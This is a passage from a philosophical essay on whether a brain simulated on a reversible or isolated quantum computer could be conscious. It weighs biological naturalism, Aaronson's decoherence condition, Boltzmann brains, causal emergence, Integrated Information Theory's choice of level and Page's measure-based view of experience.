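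In "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms. On his account, the brain's most basic predictions are about the condition of its own body, and emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of the need to regulate that body. This regulation extends to the metabolism of individual cells, so he doubts that one can separate what the brain computes from what it is made of. Metabolism needs a steady supply of energy and releases heat, so if Seth is right, every conscious being dissipates energy.

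In a well-known functionalist reply, David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every signal in the same way. The person's behaviour would never change, and it would be strange if their experience faded while they went on sincerely describing it. A defender of biological naturalism can answer that no artificial part could do everything a neuron does unless it had something like a metabolism. That may be true in practice, but the disagreement is then partly about engineering.

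One can also hold that self-maintenance matters for consciousness but that the heat it produces does not. A robot that had to find its own energy and repair its own parts would dissipate heat because it has a physical body, but that heat might contribute nothing to its experience. A candle flame also sustains itself by burning fuel, and it presumably feels nothing.

According to the life-based theories, whether a simulated brain is conscious doesn't depend on reversibility. The simulated Alice exchanges used bits for blank ones, which is a kind of metabolism within the simulation. Seth would say that simulating a metabolism is not the same as having one, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. But this objection applies equally to an ordinary supercomputer that runs the same program and gives off megawatts of heat.

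### Consciousness as the reuse of stored information

In January 2026 a paper on the physics of computation connected the word "consciousness" with reversible processing instead. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines two ratios:

χ = W / I_irr and κ = W / I_rev.

W is the work that an agent brings about in its surroundings. I_irr is the amount of information that the agent processes irreversibly, and I_rev is the amount that it transforms while keeping it recoverable. Both are measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Fagan calls χ intelligence and κ consciousness. The idea behind κ is that memories and internal models can guide behaviour repeatedly without being rebuilt. He states that κ is operational, not phenomenological, so it doesn't compete with IIT or Seth's view as an account of experience.

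Even as an operational measure, κ has odd consequences. An agent that causes 10 joules of work with 5 nats of reversible processing has a κ of 2 joules per nat. Doubling the reversible processing for the same work halves κ. Fagan interprets a high κ as a sign that an agent relies on stored structure instead of constantly rebuilding it, but I_irr doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent could repeatedly destroy and rebuild information without lowering its κ. A detonator that holds very little information and sets off a large explosion would have a very high κ.

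Fagan also links quantum measurement to dissipation. In his model, interference is lost because a detector repeatedly erases its memory to make room for new results, and his formula implies that interference survives intact if the detector erases nothing. In standard quantum theory, though, making a record removes the interference even if the detector never erases it, and making a record needn't release any heat.

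An isolated quantum computer processes nothing irreversibly, so calculating its χ would require dividing by zero, and Fagan says that a fully reversible process has no meaningful finite intelligence. Its I_rev may be huge, but its κ is zero because an isolated machine does no work on its surroundings. Fagan calculates W from the dissipation that an agent causes outside itself, so his definition of consciousness still depends on irreversibility in the environment. Suppose a simulated brain spent a minute solving a problem. If someone later acted on the answer, κ over the whole period could be positive, but it would be zero if the programmer undid the computation without copying the answer.

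## A closed universe in which all evolution is unitary

A brain passes heat and records of its activity to the air, the ground and eventually outer space. If collapse never happens and the universe has nothing outside it, each brain and everything it has ever affected are part of one isolated system that evolves unitarily. A rule that neither unitary systems nor anything inside them can have experiences would therefore imply that nobody has ever experienced anything.

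This objection doesn't apply to people who believe collapse is real, because on their view the universe doesn't evolve unitarily. Anyone else who wants to deny experience to a quantum computer has to narrow the rule, for example by applying it only to certain subsystems, to processes that leave no permanent records, or to one level of description.

The rule could instead say that a system has no experience if that system, considered by itself, evolves unitarily. Narrowing the rule this way looks easy, since the parts of a unitary whole don't usually evolve unitarily. When a CNOT gate entangles two qubits, the pair evolves unitarily, but the first qubit goes from a superposition to a mixed state, which no unitary operator acting on it alone could do. Likewise, a brain can evolve non-unitarily even if the brain and its surroundings together evolve unitarily.

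The narrowed rule protects human experience, but it gives no reason to think that a person simulated on a quantum computer is unconscious. Under it, the computer as a whole would have no experience. But the simulated person occupies only some of the computer's qubits and becomes entangled with the others, as Somers's Alice does with her sealed room, so she doesn't evolve unitarily by herself.

### A solar system in a box

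Aaronson's decoherence condition relies on records that nobody can recover. In his IBM talk, he described a cosmological version of the objection, in which an anti-de Sitter boundary encloses the whole solar system, as in Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine*. Anti-de Sitter space has a negative cosmological constant and can behave like a box with mirrored walls, so light sent outwards eventually comes back. Everything inside would evolve unitarily, perhaps with only a finite number of independent quantum states.

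In a closed universe in which all evolution is unitary, the branches of the quantum state would separate and recombine infinitely many times. Each energy component of the state has a phase that rotates at a fixed rate. If there are finitely many components, their phases all eventually return arbitrarily close to their starting values. No decoherence in such a universe would be irreversible, so by Aaronson's condition nobody in it would be conscious.

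Aaronson replied that we don't appear to live in such a box. The cosmological constant seems to be positive, so our universe is approaching de Sitter space, in which distant regions recede too fast for light to return from them. Records of what a person has done travel towards this cosmological horizon at the speed of light, and he speculated that this makes decoherence irreversible. He noted that Raphael Bousso and Leonard Susskind had explored a similar idea.

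The reply makes a theory of consciousness depend on the sign of the cosmological constant. Aaronson accepts this. If cosmologists found that the constant was negative, or would become negative, he would rethink his view rather than conclude that we had never been conscious. That is sensible, but it weakens the condition. A person in the box could have the same brain as one of us, and the same surroundings for billions of years. She would be as sure of her own experience as we are of ours, and we are sure of ours without knowing the sign of the constant.

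A positive cosmological constant may not be enough to remove records permanently, either. The horizon has a finite entropy of about 10¹²³. Some physicists infer from black holes that one should describe only the near side of a horizon, with everything beyond it encoded on a surface just inside. On this idea, called horizon complementarity, the number of independent quantum states is also finite, at about e to the power 10¹²³. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2015), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum*, explain that the horizon would then absorb whatever reached it and eventually emit it again. The records would therefore come back, as they would in a closed box.

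They also say that if our vacuum can decay into one with a cosmological constant of zero, the complete theory has infinitely many independent states, and what leaves does not have to return. So Aaronson's reply depends on both the sign of the constant and an open question in quantum gravity. He could instead require only that records last a very long time, but a large enough quantum computer could keep such records in its own memory while it simulated someone.

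### Boltzmann brains

The far future of a universe like ours raises another problem about observers. Once the stars have burned out and the remaining matter has dispersed, only empty de Sitter space is left, at a temperature of roughly 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. In ordinary statistical physics, a system in equilibrium occasionally falls into a more orderly arrangement by chance, with probability about e^(−ΔS), where ΔS is the drop in entropy. This probability is extremely small for a brain, but given infinite time, it would seem that such brains must form infinitely often, many of them with exactly the thoughts and memories you have now.

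These are Boltzmann brains. According to Boddy and colleagues, the main problem with a universe full of them is that many observers would share our impressions of the world, yet those impressions would have arisen at random and would be no guide to what the world is like.

They argue that, on Everett's interpretation, the brains never form in many cosmological models. As space expands, stray particles leave through the horizon, and each region settles into the vacuum long before a brain would have had time to appear. The vacuum is a stationary state, so only its overall phase changes, which has no physical significance, and its physical properties stay the same at all times.

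On their analysis, people use "quantum fluctuation" for three different things:

- the spread in the results that a measurement could give, which exists even in a stationary state
- a real change in a system's detailed state, as when gas molecules move around
- the varying results of repeated measurements, each of which makes the quantum state branch.

The vacuum contains only a spread of possible measurement results. Somebody who measured a region of it would have a tiny probability of finding a brain, but nobody is there to measure it. A particle detector left in de Sitter space would reach equilibrium and stop changing. Near an evaporating black hole, which isn't stationary, a detector would keep registering particles.

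The argument fails if the number of independent states is finite, as *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014) already acknowledged. The quantum state then keeps changing, and Boltzmann brains do form.

Aaronson used his condition to argue that Boltzmann brains are not conscious, but if Boddy and colleagues are right, it is of little use here. Boltzmann brains would not exist in a universe that settles into a stationary vacuum, so the condition would only matter in a finite universe, where they do exist. But the records of ordinary people also return from the horizon there, so by his condition we would not be conscious either.

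### Whether anything happens in a stationary state

*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) reports an objection by Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel that the state of a region can be constant even though things are happening there, if the rest of the universe contains a record of what is happening.

For example, if the feedback dyad is in an even mixture of 01 and 10, the mixture never changes, because each step turns 01 into 10 and 10 into 01. But if something outside the dyad has recorded which state it started in, both bits flip at every step in each branch.

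Even without an outside record, the answer depends on the description. SWAP leaves the superposition (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 unchanged. One can describe the dyad as staying in that superposition, or as having two alternative histories, one running 01, 10, 01 and the other 10, 01, 10. The two histories can't interfere, because they never reach the same state at the same time. Both descriptions meet the decoherent histories approach's condition for assigning probabilities to sequences of events. Boddy and colleagues discuss a larger example suggested by Seth Lloyd, an oscillator in its lowest energy state. One can describe it either as completely still or as a set of histories in which it swings back and forth.

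They conclude that passing this test doesn't show that a history really happens. They tentatively also require an objective division between large-scale systems and their environment, and branching of the usual kind across that division. They admit that this still needs a precise definition and a justification.

Their argument doesn't carry over to quantum computers in any case. An isolated computer in the middle of a calculation is usually not in a stationary state, so its properties change over time. A supporter of IIT 4.0 also can't use the argument, because under IIT 4.0 even an unchanging classical dyad is conscious.

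### Irreversible groups of reversible states

People, neurons and transistors are all large-scale things, so perhaps the rule should apply only to large-scale descriptions. A reversible system can look irreversible when described at a large scale. For example, suppose a system cycles through four states, 1→2→3→4→1, and an observer can tell only whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. A system in {1, 2} stays in that group at the next step if its state is 1 and leaves if its state is 2.

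The detailed cycle has an effective information of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Averaging over the states inside each group gives that group an equal probability of leading to itself or to the other. Knowing the present group therefore does not help predict the next one, so the effective information for the groups is 0.

| Description | What happens next | Effective information (bits) | Average reversibility γ |
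|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | The next state, with certainty | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | Even odds of staying or changing | 0 | 0.5 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | Always a change | 1 | 1 |

(The last column gives a measure by Zhang and colleagues, explained below.)

The cycle also shows how entropy can rise under reversible laws. Suppose the system starts in state 1 or 2 with equal odds. The observer knows which group it is in, so the uncertainty about the group is 0 bits. One step later the state is 2 or 3, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. After another step the state is 3 or 4, and the uncertainty is 0 again. A gas has vastly more states, so the corresponding return takes too long for anyone ever to see it. This is the usual explanation of why heat spreads even though the laws governing the molecules are reversible. The sealed solar system is an intermediate case, in which the return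 matters only because Aaronson's condition covers all future time.

The figure of 0 bits depends on averaging within each group at every step, which produces the irreversibility. Left alone, the system passes through the groups in the order {1, 2}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {3, 4}, and an observer who remembers the last two groups can always predict the next. According to Barrett and colleagues, IIT's transition probability matrix has no unique definition for a system with this kind of memory.

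### When a coarser description is better

Grouping can also raise effective information. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi called this causal emergence in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). In *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024), Zhang, Tao and colleagues give a simple example with four states, three of which behave identically. Merging those three into one leaves two states with perfectly predictable behaviour and raises the effective information from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

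Causal emergence can't occur in a reversible system, because its effective information is already the maximum for its number of states. Grouping states lowers that maximum, so it can only reduce effective information. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) makes the same point for deterministic systems, which show causal emergence only if several states lead to the same successor. *Consilience in Causation* compared several measures of causation and found more emergence when the detailed level was less deterministic and more degenerate.

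Zhang and colleagues conclude that the emergence of causality is essentially the emergence of reversibility. They measure how close a system is to being reversible by adding up the singular values of its transition probability matrix. These values measure how strongly the matrix preserves differences between states. Dividing the sum by the number of states gives γ, which is 1 for a reversible system. In one network of six binary units, merging the 64 states into 8 raises γ from 0.32 to 1.

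*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) cautions that γ and effective information measure different things, even though one framework can accommodate both. But by both measures, a coarser description of a system is a better causal account than a detailed one when it is more reversible. This counts against the idea that a large-scale description matters because it is irreversible.

Taken literally, this research also has the awkward consequence that, in a universe reversible in every detail, the finest description of the whole universe always has the most effective information. A brain is different because it is only part of the universe. Without a complete description of its surroundings, its atoms behave noisily, and many of their arrangements lead to the same later one, so grouping them into neurons may well increase effective information. *Quantifying emergent complexity*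 adds that predicting a system from its particles isn't the same as finding its causes. In principle, the positions of all the air molecules in a room would predict the thermostat's reading, but they would poorly explain what controls it.

### The level that IIT selects

IIT's exclusion rule compares φ, not effective information, and φ requires units. To apply the rule to the four-state cycle, one has to write the states as two bits, A and B. There is more than one way to do this:

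1. Let the states be 00, 01, 11 and 10. A then always copies B, and B always takes the opposite of A. The bits form a feedback loop, and under IIT 4.0 φ is positive, as it is for the dyad.
2. Let the states be 00, 01, 10 and 11, as in binary counting. B then flips at every step whatever A is. Cutting the connection from A to B costs nothing, and φ is zero.

In both codes, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} correspond to A = 0 and A = 1. The grouped description has a φ of zero because the present group doesn't specify the next one. So with the first code, the detailed, reversible level has the higher φ and is the one that counts under IIT 4.0. With the second code, the two bits are not a conscious system under the theory, even though the cycle is the same.

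In IIT, a coarser level can have a higher φ than a finer one even where the finer level specifies more, because a cut may affect the coarser level more. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) shows a system in which the same cut affects the large-scale description more than the detailed one. But one can't group units at will. Albantakis and colleagues require the parts of a larger unit to have a higher φ together than any smaller set of them has. Otherwise, they say, one could "make something out of nothing".

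Mayner and colleagues test this on two noisy AND gates. Each gate switches on with probability 1 − p if both gates are on, and with probability of about p otherwise. The coarser description is a single unit that is on only when both gates are on. In an earlier paper on intrinsic units, Marshall and colleagues found that this single unit has more integrated information than the pair when p = 0.05. Under the 2025 revision, which also requires some uncertainty about the next state, the pair has more at that value, and the single unit has more only when p is above 0.096. Which level is conscious therefore depends on the amount of noise and the version of the theory.

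The revision at first seems to allow consciousness in a reversible universe. Consider a system that cycles through eight states, divided into the groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. At the level of individual states, the system is deterministic, so its revised φ is zero. At the level of groups, it stays in the same group with probability 3/4, which gives a specification of 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.44 ibits and a differentiation of −log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.42 ibits. φ is the smaller of these, and it is close to 0.427, the highest value that Mayner and colleagues found for any single two-state unit. If one may treat the two groups as the states of a unit, a perfectly reversible system is conscious at the coarser level.

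But the rule about parts seems to forbid this, because the three bits that encode the eight states have a revised φ of zero, which can't be higher than that of any smaller set. If the rule applies unchanged, no coarser unit can form in a deterministic, reversible classical system, and nothing in it is conscious at any level. If our universe were such a system, we would have no experience.

Mayner and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, since they count coarse-graining as a source of uncertainty, and perhaps a future version of the rule will allow for that. They appeal to quantum mechanics for uncertainty at the finest level, "most clearly" to collapse models. As it stands, the revised theory may need real randomness at that level, in which case the objection from a closed unitary universe also applies to IIT.

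### No entity within a single branch

Quantum theory makes it even harder to choose the level at which to apply IIT. In Everett's interpretation, a person who sees one definite result exists in one branch of the universal state. Albantakis and colleagues point out that IIT cannot identify that person, because at the fundamental level it would identify only subsets of the whole universal state, never a subset within one branch.

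When a CNOT gate receives the input +0, the structure of the whole differs from that of either branch and from the two branches' structures added together. In the whole, only the two input qubits together specify an effect, of 2 ibits. The resulting Bell state has one branch with 00 and another with 11. In either branch by itself, qubit A specifies an effect of 1 ibit, and the two input qubits together specify another of 1 ibit.

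One can apply the formulas inside a branch, but Albantakis and colleagues see no principled reason to do so in a fundamental theory of consciousness, and they don't think decoherence provides one. Decoherence explains why someone in one branch can ignore the other branches when making predictions, but it doesn't remove them from the universal state. The separation it produces is also gradual, whereas IIT requires a conscious system to have exact borders. They say any theory that uses causal, informational or computational means to find conscious beings in the universal state has the same difficulty.

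One also has to divide the universe into parts before looking for subsets. The two ways of writing the four-state cycle as bits are a small example of this problem. A quantum field, similarly, can be described by its value at each place or as a collection of waves that each fill all of space. Both divisions fit the same universal state and the same evolution.

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark called the choice between such divisions the quantum factorization problem. He asked why observers perceive a world of objects in ordinary space and proposed that principles like IIT's might explain it. On this proposal, the right division yields objects that are strongly integrated internally and fairly independent of one another. Independence alone is a bad criterion, because Tegmark found that making the parts as independent as possible leads to a description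 in terms of fixed energies, in which nothing changes.

The attempt to save the rule by narrowing it to subsystems requires first saying what the systems are, since only then can a system count as open or isolated. Aaronson proposes dividing the world by position, which seems good enough for brains and tables but leaves open what counts as the system for a simulated person.

### Experiences with a measure but no collapse

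The physicist Don Page has defended a view on which none of these narrowed rules is needed. He set it out in *Sensible Quantum Mechanics* (1995) and later called it "Mindless Sensationalism". The universe has a quantum state that never collapses. For every possible experience p there is an "awareness operator" A(p), and the measure of the experience is the expectation value of that operator in the quantum state,

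m(p) = ⟨ψ|A(p)|ψ⟩.

Every experience with a positive measure exists. Probabilities enter only through the measure, so one should expect one's own experience to be of a kind that has a relatively large share of the total measure.

If Wigner's friend is in an equal superposition of having seen 0 and having seen 1, and the operator for each experience tests for the corresponding state of the friend's brain, then each experience has a measure of 1/2. The operators apply directly to the universal state, so nobody has to say where one branch ends and the next begins. This avoids the difficulty that Albantakis and colleagues found in IIT. However, the awareness operators are extra laws of nature, and nobody knows what they are, whereas IIT is at least an attempt to derive the content of an experience from a system's causal structure.

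Page's view also conflicts with the argument that nothing happens in a vacuum. In his view, if the operator for your present experience has even a tiny expectation value in each region of empty space, that experience has a positive measure there, whether or not the vacuum changes. Boddy and colleagues deny that a nonzero amplitude means something actually happens. For Page, an experience doesn't have to be an event in a branching history, so he has to take Boltzmann brains seriously. In 2006 he argued that our universe might be likely to decay within about 20 billion years, because otherwise Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber ordinary observers.

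I find Boddy and colleagues more convincing about the vacuum, because a brain that never does anything seems unlikely to have a thought. But a brain simulated on an isolated quantum computer does go through a sequence of states, and Page's formula doesn't exclude it. If the operators depend only on the computer's state at each moment, the formula also implies an answer to Aaronson's question about the second minute. While U† undoes the simulation, the computer passes through the same states in reverse order, so each experience receives the same measure again.
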